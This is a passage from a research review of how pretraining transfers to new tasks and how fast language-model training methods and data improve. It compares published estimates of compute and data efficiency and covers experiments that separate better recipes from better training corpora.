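Pretraining made the results worse for small networks with plenty of data. Networks of 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Some small pretrained networks never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a network of their size can make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the parameters in a state that makes the network less able to adapt than a fresh one. They didn't test whether better tuning would prevent it.

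The transfer formula can't represent harm from pretraining, because D_T is always positive. For 1 million parameters and a billion characters of Python, it gives a multiplier of 1.15, although the value measured in experiments was below 1.

A similar reversal occurs in much larger networks. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) took a network of 2 billion parameters pretrained on many languages and trained it further on a single one. The pretrained network started well ahead of a fresh network trained only on that language, but the fresh network overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers offer no explanation.

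Pretraining can do harm with little data too, if what the network learned from it isn't useful for the new task. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025), networks had to memorize arbitrary pairings, where knowledge of language doesn't help. Pretrained networks ended with a higher loss than networks trained from scratch.

Repetition in the pretraining data may be one cause of ossification. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) tested this by pretraining networks on heavily repeated text. When repeated tokens made up 90 per cent of training, the fine-tuned network performed like a network 1.6 times smaller trained from scratch. Exact repeats probably don't explain most ordinary cases, because it took such extreme repetition to produce a large effect, but the researchers suspect that near-duplicates also contribute.

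Very long pretraining is another possible cause. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining on general web text can make later fine-tuning less successful, even though the pretraining loss keeps falling. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, examined how this depends on network size. They trained networks of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens. After each full rotation they trained a copy of the network on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell.

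At first, more pretraining generally helped the larger networks learn Vietnamese. Later it began to hurt. The smallest networks got worse after the first rotation, while one with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh. The turning point followed

tokens before decline = 5 billion × 0.000013 × N^0.83

so a network ten times as large can train for 6.7 times as long before its ability to learn declines. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens. That agrees with the earlier finding that networks of this size fine-tune less well after more than 2 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters it gives about 9 trillion, and the earlier experiments found no consistent decline at that size after 2 trillion.

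These turning points lie far beyond compute-optimal training, which usually uses 20 tokens per parameter. A billion-parameter network would reach its turning point at 1,800 tokens per parameter, and a trillion-parameter network at about 540. The trillion-parameter figure is a rough guide at best, since such a network is about 3,000 times as large as any in the experiment. If the formula holds, the harm mainly affects small networks that developers train for a very long time.

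Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each network with its own earlier state, not with a fresh network, so a decline means that pretraining had lost some of its benefit but not necessarily that it had become worse than none. The decline also appeared when the researchers mixed all eight languages together, so sudden switches between languages didn't cause it. They reset the optimizer and restarted the learning rate before every test, which also rules out a stale optimizer. They found layers in which most units had become nearly inactive, but neither this nor any other measure they tried tracked the decline in every network.

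Some of the harm may be avoidable. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the common weight decay of 0.1, and they cite a 2026 result that stronger weight decay during pretraining makes a network easier to adapt, even though it raises the pretraining loss. A developer who chooses settings by pretraining loss alone could therefore pick a network that is worse for new tasks.

### Other tasks and languages

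Later studies support the general pattern that pretraining is worth most when the new task has little data and the network is large. They give less support to the exact formula, and its exponents vary from task to task.

In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), a robot arm learned from videos of other robots and from demonstrations on its own hardware. The videos helped less as the number of demonstrations grew. On tasks with no demonstrations, the arm succeeded 48.6 per cent of the time with the videos and almost never without them. The formula of Hernandez and colleagues fails in this case because it gives no transfer when D_F is zero, so they treat one character of data as if it were none.

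Two chemistry studies pretrained networks on the results of approximate calculations, which take little compute, and fine-tuned them on the results of accurate calculations, which take much more. In *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields* (2025), pretraining reduced the error by 92 per cent when there were 1,000 accurate results and by 70 per cent when there were 100,000. A network trained on 45,000 approximate results and 1,000 accurate ones outperformed a network trained on 10,000 approximate and 100,000 accurate ones. In *Transfer learning of GW-Bethe-Salpeter Equation excitation energies* (2025), pretrained networks needed at most a third as many accurate results as networks trained from scratch, a data multiplier of at least 3.

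The effect of size has also appeared outside language. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) covers 300 fine-tuning runs on particle physics data, with networks of twelve sizes. Pretraining that included hypothetical particles outside the standard theory lowered the loss at every size, and by more in the larger networks. For image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data mattered most, followed by network size, while the amount of fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect. A low α would produce that modest effect. But neither study measures the benefit of pretraining as effective data, so they can't confirm the value of 0.38 or 0.18.

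Longpre and colleagues used a different formula for languages. They put effective data into the Chinchilla loss formula in place of D, and calculated it as

effective data = target-language tokens + τ₁ × tokens of language 1 + τ₂ × tokens of language 2 + …

with a discount for repeated text. Each weight τ gives the value of one token of another language. If τ is 0.1, ten such tokens are worth one token of the target language. Unlike in the Python formula, the contribution of the other languages doesn't depend on network size or on the amount of target-language text. It grows with the amount of other text, which Hernandez and colleagues held fixed. On mixtures of languages left out of the fit, the new formula accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 61 per cent for the ordinary Chinchilla formula.

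Adding up weighted tokens doesn't work when other data interfere strongly with the target. Suppose the target has 1 billion tokens and the other source has 100 billion with a weight of −0.02. Effective data would then be 1 − 2 = −1 billion tokens, which is impossible. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) avoids this by multiplying the effective amount by a positive factor that depends on the other data and is below 1 if they interfere.

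Interference between languages is common when text is plentiful. Longpre and colleagues trained networks of 2 billion parameters on equal amounts of two languages and compared each with a network trained on 42 billion tokens of one language alone. On a scale where 0 means that the second language neither helps nor hurts, pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. At about 20 tokens of the target language per parameter, the Python results would also suggest little room for benefit. Transfer can also be one-sided. Over all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much the second helped the first.

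Theory gives no reason to expect the same exponent for every task. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) analysed a simple linear model that learns the same rule from two datasets in turn. Using both datasets made the error fall at a faster rate than using either alone, but only for certain combinations of dataset sizes and how the inputs vary. In the other cases, one dataset alone determined the rate.

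Measured exponents do differ widely. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a network of 2.8 billion parameters on five kinds of data, starting from 15 different stages of its pretraining. He used the formula

L = (A/pᵃ + G)/fᵇ + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss floor. G is the transfer gap, the part of the loss that only fine-tuning data can reduce, however long pretraining lasts. The pretraining exponent a stayed between 0.61 and 0.76, but the fine-tuning exponent b ranged from 0.059 for mathematics papers to 0.228 for the genome of a cat. Doubling the fine-tuning data would therefore remove 4 per cent of the loss above the floor for the mathematics papers and 15 per cent for the genome. Barnett used very small fine-tuning sets and only one network size, so his results don't test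 the 2.4-fold gain from a tenfold larger network.

A developer with a new task therefore has to measure its exponent. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1 per cent and then 10 per cent of the available examples before paying for more. If the tenfold increase barely lowers the loss, another probably won't lower it much either, and the money may be better spent on a larger pretrained network.

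## Measuring how fast training methods improve

An experimenter can measure the effect of network size or pretraining with a single set of runs. Training methods improve over years, so researchers compare methods from different dates and report a rate of improvement. They can train models with old and new methods until each reaches the same score, or they can collect published models from many years and fit a scaling law that includes the date. Almost all published rates are for savings in compute. Converting them into savings in data requires an assumption about how the new methods help, and the evidence for any particular assumption is weak.

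### Retraining to the same score

The first procedure, from image recognition, measures how much computation a network needs in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained AlexNet for 90 passes over ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and its five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. They then trained later networks and counted the operations each had used when it first matched that score.

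The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. That is a saving of about 1.7 times a year, or a halving every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also split the saving into fewer passes over the photographs and less calculation per pass:

| Network | Passes needed | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from cheaper passes | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
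| GoogLeNet (2014) | about 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | about 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | about 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" describes the reduction in passes as data efficiency, but every network trained on the same photographs. EfficientNet went through them about four times, compared with 90 for AlexNet, so it processed far fewer images in total but no fewer unique ones. EfficientNet might also have matched AlexNet with a fraction of the photographs, but finding out would have required training it on smaller collections.

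The 44-fold figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The learning-rate schedule also mattered. At first, many of the newer networks reached the target just after a sudden cut in the learning rate at pass 30. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured gain often rose by a factor of two to four, while final accuracy changed little.

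The choice of target matters even more, as it does when comparing amounts of data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the pace of improvement measured by this procedure could vary about tenfold depending on the target.

### Adding the date to a scaling law

Erdil and Besiroglu used the second procedure, which needs no new training. They fitted a formula to published results for image-recognition networks. In the formula, accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year. The year appears twice, once with compute and once with data, so the formula allows methods to become more efficient in their use of compute, data or both.

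In the compute part of the fit, a year of progress raises the score by 0.159, and multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raises it by 0.154. A year of progress therefore raises the score as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. The published estimate is slightly lower, at about 2.5 times a year. It has compute needs halving every nine months, with a confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

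The same calculation for data gives e^(0.019/0.063), a yearly gain equivalent to having 1.35 times as much data. But the interval for the 0.019 is −0.036 to 0.089. If the other coefficient stays at 0.063, the yearly change could be anything from a loss of almost half the data's value to a fourfold gain. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that most progress had saved compute, and they could detect no trend in data efficiency.

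Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to text. They collected the losses of about 230 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on three standard test sets. Their starting point was the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with effective quantities in place of the real ones:

L = E + A/N_effᵅ + B/D_effᵝ

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

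D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. If d is 0.7, for example, D_eff doubles every year, so a model from one year after the reference year learns as much from a billion tokens as a reference-year model does from two billion. n is the corresponding rate for parameters. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of e^(n + d) each year.

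With the preferred version of the formula, which leaves out the floor E, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency improved about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relied on a 2024 study for its range of 2 to 6 times a year.

At this fit's central values, nearly all the progress is in data efficiency. The yearly gain is e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.5 times, for tokens and e^(0.004/0.068), or 1.06 times, for parameters. This does not prove that data needs fall by more than half each year, because neither date coefficient, 0.036 or 0.004, differs significantly from zero. The data exponent of 0.040 is also uncertain. At the ends of its interval, 0.023 and 0.062, the token gain would be 4.8 or 1.8 times a year.

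### Why published models rarely settle the split

An invented example shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose that in 2020 a developer trained a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, and in 2022 another developer reached the same loss with half as many parameters and tokens. Compute fell fourfold in two years. The shared loss is 2.53 according to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with corrected constants, and at least three explanations fit these figures equally well.

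| Explanation | Value of a 2022 token, in 2020 tokens | Value of a 2022 parameter, in 2020 parameters | Loss of the 2022 network if trained on 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods use only text better | 4.8 | 1 | 2.38 |
| They use both better | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| They use only parameters better | 1 | 5.3 | 2.27 |

The yearly gain in data efficiency is 2.2 under the first explanation, 1.4 under the second and nothing under the third. To choose between them, somebody would have to train the 2022 network on far more text than usual for its size, where the three predictions (last column) are spaced in steps of about 0.05. Developers rarely publish such unbalanced networks. They tend to increase size, text and quality of methods together, so the separate contributions are hard to see in published results. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum discussion of the vision study,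 proposes a collection that includes models with unusual amounts of compute and data for their year.

The estimates of Ho and colleagues show this pattern. When they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of their models, a high trend for tokens went with a low trend for parameters, and vice versa, but the sum of the two was positive in 95 per cent of cases. Their data therefore support a fall in compute needs but not a particular split between tokens and parameters. Anson Ho, who co-led the study, makes the same point in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes credited parameters, rather than tokens, with most of the progress.

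Even a precise split would leave a problem for the comparison with human learners, because D_eff rises both when methods learn more from each token and when developers choose better text. Ho and colleagues couldn't separate these two effects, and Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to better text.

The total is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the formula treats every model published in a given year as equally well designed. Whitfill (2025), in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, points out that developers with better methods may also have larger budgets. In that case, the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If the best methods come from developers with small budgets, the estimate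 is too high. According to Epoch AI, progress might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate after correcting for this bias.

### Faster estimates for recent models

The three test sets in the 2024 study measure only how well a model predicts text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of abilities by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. It gives each model a single capability score and each test a difficulty, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the model's results as well as possible. These scores allow comparisons between models that have no test in common.

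Separating methods from compute requires knowing how much capability rises when only compute changes. One estimate comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained in the same way. On average, ten times as much compute added 0.39 to the capability score. Among the leading models, the score at a given amount of compute rose by 0.30 a year. A year of progress in methods therefore raised the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6.

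That figure is based on only twelve Llama models, and the estimate varies across the three families. The first family alone gives 5 times a year, the second 4 and the third 20. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 and 50. The team was suspicious of the third family's result but found no good reason to exclude it.

The highest estimates are for what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a combined test score, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The line's slope gives the yearly saving. The median across all levels was 16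 times a year, while an average that gave more weight to the levels the analyst trusted most was 60 times. The post's overall forecast for the following year is about 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Rates of improvement estimated from only a few models can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. The difference in compute came from different choices the two companies made at almost the same time.

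Catch-up estimates also include savings that have little to do with learning from less data. A company can match last year's leading model by distilling it into a smaller one, and the estimate then usually omits the compute and text used to train the large model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3 per cent of its training compute. The study with the Llama families excluded distilled models for this reason. Newer models may also be better prepared for the particular tests, and those trained to reason at length use extra compute each time they answer, which is not counted as training compute.

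Ho's own guess, in the Epoch AI review, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. He also explains why such a figure is hard to believe if it refers only to new algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so DeepSeek-V3's design would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two networks are too similar for so large a gain.

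### Gains that appear only at large scale

Part of the answer may be that some methods save more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* went back to retraining, first replacing a small transformer's modern components one at a time with older ones. Most of the changes developers had made since 2017 each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from an older type of network, gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvement was only a factor of 7.9.

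That older type was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the standard choice before the transformer. Its disadvantage relative to the transformer grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. The changes made to the transformer since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same proportion at every scale tested.

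The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated compute saving in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Over the eleven years from 2012, this comes to a factor of 2.1 a year. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest network had 29 million parameters. The figure of 352 also depends heavily on a small difference between two slopes, and the team tuned LSTMs less thoroughly than the field has tuned transformers.

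If the slopes are right, measured efficiency can keep rising every year without any new inventions. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A series of transformers that grew at that rate, with no change in design, would seem to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The same series would show no progress when measured against an ordinary transformer.

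The gain at small scale is the one that matters for a learner with as much text as a person gets. At 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens suit a network of 10 million parameters, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations to train. At about that scale, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the total improvement at around 20-fold, or a factor of 1.3 a year. This rate is only a rough guide, because a developer with so little text could train a larger network over many passes, which would use more computation. But it shows that a rate measured on the largest models would be misleading if applied to the amount of text a child gets.

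### From compute gains to data gains

The formula for compute gives a simple conversion. If a method makes each parameter worth g_N old parameters and each token worth g_D old tokens, then

compute gain = g_N × g_D

Compute-optimal training uses extra compute to increase model size and training text by about the same factor. If a better method acts like extra compute used in this way, its data gain is the square root of its compute gain. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three would then cut the text needed by a factor of about 1.7.

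| Estimate | Compute gain a year | Data gain a year, even split | Data gain a year, if only tokens gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 4.0 | 16 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 7.7 | 60 |

The third column is set by convention, not measured. Some methods only reduce the computation in each training step, for example by skipping calculations that hardly affect the result. The network still needs the same number of tokens, so the data gain is 1 however large the compute gain is.

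The developer could use the saved compute to train a larger network, which would need less text, but this saving soon levels off. According to the corrected fit, a network three times the compute-optimal size reaches the same loss with 2.2 times less text. Ten years of threefold annual gains would allow a network about 59,000 times as large, but would reduce the text only 6.9-fold in total, because even infinite size saves no more than 7.1-fold. Compounding the 2.2-fold saving over ten years would wrongly give more than 2,600-fold. The saving is also part of the effect of size, so adding it to the effect of better methods would count it twice.

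An even split would also turn the 3.7-fold gain from balancing size and text better into a 1.9-fold saving in text, even though that gain, like Chinchilla's, comes from using more text. The gain is only a small part of the 2023 total.

The conversion is almost meaningless for the MIRI figures, because they include reinforcement learning, reasoning and possibly distillation, none of which follows a formula with one network size and one amount of text. A data efficiency figure of 7.7 times a year would have no support beyond the arithmetic.

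### Holding the text fixed

A more direct approach is to train the methods of different years on the same text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did this with seven publicly documented recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025. The recipes differ in network design, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, among other things. Every run used the same tokenizer and at most 10¹⁹ operations. For each recipe and compute budget, Patel and Han searched for the best balance between network size and amount of text. They tested the networks on ten fairly easy sets of questions and compared how much compute each recipe needed to reach the same average score.

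From 2019 to 2025 the recipes became 3.7 times as compute-efficient, a gain of 1.24 times a year. The error range for the yearly gain is 1.19 to 1.29, though Patel and Han think the true uncertainty is larger because the learning rate was the only setting they tuned carefully. With an even split, the total gain means needing 1.9 times less text after six years, or 1.11 times less each year. If the whole gain came from better use of text, the yearly figure would be 1.24. Both yearly figures are far below the 1.7 that the same conversion gives for the 2024 estimate, which includes the effect of better text.

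The result could be too low for today's largest models. Many of the changes in those six years made large runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting larger networks into memory, and they bring little benefit at 10¹⁹ operations. Companies may also have better recipes than the ones they publish. The test scores are also noisy. One recipe, GPT-NeoX, scored worse on the tests than GPT-2 at the largest budget even though it had a lower loss on new text.

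An older comparison kept the data fixed over a much longer period. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for recognizing handwritten digits and added modern techniques step by step. According to Ho and colleagues, he cut its error rate by 60 per cent without changing its size. How much extra data would give the same improvement depends on how quickly error falls as the number of examples, D, grows. If error falls as D to the power −0.5, it would take 6 times as many examples. If it falls as D to the power −0.25, it would take 39 times as many. Over 33 years, those are gains of only 1.06 and 1.12 times a year, although a single small task can't represent the whole field.

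Measured rates are much faster in reinforcement learning, where researchers count how much practice a program needs. A 2021 analysis by Florian Dorner, summarized by Ho and colleagues, found that the practice needed to reach a given score in video games and simulated movement tasks halved every 5 to 18 months. Data efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 1.6 to 5.3 a year, a figure measured directly rather than converted from compute. Some of this gain came from researchers tuning their programs specifically to learn from less practice, and Kielak's retuned DQN shows that such tuning could also have improved the old baseline.

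Language-model developers had less reason to save text in those years because the web still supplied plenty. The recipes that Patel and Han compared were meant for abundant text, so their slow improvement doesn't show how fast methods could improve if saving text were the goal. Kim and colleagues got a 3.75-fold gain from recipes meant for scarce text. That is larger than six years of progress on an even split, but their comparison doesn't measure change over time. Measuring a yearly rate for scarce text would require training a model with each year's best recipe on the same few hundred million tokens, using as many passes and as much regularization as improved the result.

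## Telling better methods apart from better data

If better training recipes account for only a small part of the progress, better text may explain much of the rest. A newer model can need fewer tokens because it learns more from the same text, or because its developers chose more informative text. The company benefits in both cases, but only in the first has the model become better at learning.

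Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides better data into quantity (more text of a kind the developer already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (data on skills that were missing).

### Buying data one skill at a time

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that recent progress has come mainly from broader and better data. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit experts to produce training examples for particular skills. One job advertisement is for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and another is for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He sees reinforcement learning as another way to supply better data, because it uses compute to find good answers and then trains the model to produce them. This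 works only if the model already has some chance of answering correctly, so developers need the expert examples as well.

The spending shows that companies find expert data worth buying, but not that teaching a skill takes as many examples as it used to. If a company halved the number of examples per skill and taught four times as many skills, it would buy twice as much data even though its data efficiency had doubled. Testing Patel's claim would require counting the examples needed to reach a fixed standard on the same skill in successive years, and job advertisements don't include those counts.

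Beren Millidge makes a similar case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better. Millidge credits Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the mathematics, code and exam questions in common tests. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effects of better quality and coverage, and Millidge admits he offers no detailed evidence. He also thinks new methods have recently begun to contribute more.

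### The argument from catching up

Patel also points to how quickly weaker developers catch up. He cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. A weaker developer can copy data by paying for a leading model's answers through its public interface, but it can't copy training tricks or design details that way. Patel reasons that catching up would take longer if those tricks and details drove progress.

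Copying data seems affordable. In *What I learned this week* (2026), Patel calculates that a trillion tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $25 million, at $25 per million tokens. He doesn't know whether a trillion tokens would be enough. Leading companies hide their models' reasoning to make copying harder, but a lagging company can ask the model to write out its steps in the answer. A company that builds a coding product on another company's model can also train its own model on the final code its users accept.

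The claim that methods don't spread is the weak step in this argument. Developers publish many of their methods, including all seven recipes in Patel's later experiment with Han, and researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. In its review of the evidence, Epoch AI points out that if new algorithms are easy to replicate, competitors will catch up soon after a breakthrough. We would therefore expect a short lag whether data or methods drive progress.

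DeepSeek was a laggard that seems to have relied on better methods for its V3 model. The final training run took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Epoch AI credits a more efficient attention mechanism, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, and less precise arithmetic. The two models had different training data, so data could explain part of the difference. These methods also mainly reduce the computation needed for each token, so the comparison is weak evidence about how many tokens a model needs.

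A better test would be to train one model with a laggard's recipe and another with a leader's recipe, both on the same text. If the two models did equally well, the laggard would have caught up on methods too, and the short lag would not be evidence that data matter more than methods.

### Estimates of the share that comes from data

Forethought's post concedes that a large fraction of the measured efficiency gains may come from better data, but doesn't measure the fraction. This possibility weakens the post's forecasts, which extrapolate those gains to a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI software. Filtering and expert demonstrations raise data towards the level of the best human work, and going beyond that level should be harder. The post also notes that the effect is probably small if progress hasn't slowed in areas where data are already close to that level.

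In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have made training at most about ten times as efficient since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text. He puts data in a separate category, along with methods for handling long passages, engineering for particular hardware, and changes such as reasoning that a single efficiency figure doesn't capture.

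As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. He suggests this breakdown of the roughly 600-fold saving:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lower hardware costs | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for the hardware and setup | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factor of 8 is a guess that makes the product equal 600. If learning algorithms had contributed a factor of 10, data would need to contribute only a factor of 4. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models. His breakdown shows that a large contribution from data is plausible, but it can't establish how large.

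Crediting data with every gain that known methods fail to explain is also risky. The small-scale experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounted for less than a factor of 10 of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales could explain most of the rest. The estimate is based on how well models predict standard texts, so training data chosen to help with exam questions might barely affect it.

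### Crossing methods with corpora

Millidge proposes a direct test: train an old and a new method on an old and a new corpus (a body of training text), with the same compute each time. To measure data efficiency, the experimenter would also vary the number of tokens and find how many each combination needs to reach the same score. The score has to come from a shared test, because losses on different corpora aren't comparable. Here is an invented result:

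| Tokens needed | Old corpus | New corpus | Gain from the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 billion | 25 billion | 4 |
| New method | 50 billion | 10 billion | 5 |
| Gain from the method | 2 | 2.5 | |

Comparing only the oldest and newest combinations gives a tenfold gain but doesn't show how much came from the method and how much from the corpus. All four results together show that the new method saves more on the new corpus than on the old one. To average a change's two gains, we multiply them and take the square root, which gives 2.2 for the method and 4.5 for the corpus. These averages multiply to 10. Without the result for the new method on the new corpus, one would multiply the separate gains of 2 and 4 and expect a gain of only 8.

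In the closest published experiment, Patel and Han combined their recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public corpora from the same years. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that had received enough votes on Reddit. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on much broader collections of web pages and uses more sophisticated filters. At 10¹⁹ operations, better corpora cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. These factors multiply, so better data account for about two thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

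The gains from the recipe and the corpus were mostly independent. A sum of one contribution for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. The remaining 12 per cent includes noise and any tendency for particular recipes to suit particular corpora.

The 12.0-fold compute saving comes mostly from the content of the text rather than its quantity. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a network of 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even the 2019 corpus is larger than that. If the saving split evenly between network size and text, the better corpora would reduce the tokens needed by a factor of about 3.5.

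The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters most for small networks, which have little capacity to waste. Their test questions, mostly multiple-choice, may also favour corpora that resemble exam material. The experiment covered only pretraining, so it can't test Patel's claims about expert demonstrations. Testing those claims would require trying both old and new methods on both old and new sets of demonstrations.

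Other experiments have varied data and methods separately. In 2023, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* reported that better data clearly raised test scores, while the new network design slightly lowered them and mainly made training and use easier to scale. That design also made the networks smaller, which the comparison didn't correct for. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cited Nvidia's results for models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens from one of three modern corpora. Their average scores on ten tests were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. The spread of about 7 points was larger than the gain from the change in network design that the paper tested. The best corpus included text rewritten by language models, so filtering doesn't explain the whole difference.

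Methods can also improve quickly when many people work on a single task. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a different contest from Q Labs' Slowrun, compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes 82 improvements since May 2024 that together made training 33 times as fast on the same task. But the contest measures how long training takes, and some of the gain comes from software that uses the chips better, which saves no data. For example, one update to a standard software library made training 9 per cent faster, according to Byrnes.

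The loss figures that companies publish for their largest models don't separate better methods from better data either. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models, all on the same held-out text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. The held-out text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on more or better code could lower the loss without any new method. A larger network could do the same.

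### Changing only the filter

Filtering experiments keep the training method the same and change which web pages the model is trained on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that ranks pages by similarity to practice questions from standard tests and, by default, keeps the top tenth of the text. The researchers trained more than 500 models, using 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations each. Training on the filtered text was 2.1 times as compute-efficient as training on DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered corpus, and 4.7 times as efficient as training on the same pool without this last stage of filtering.

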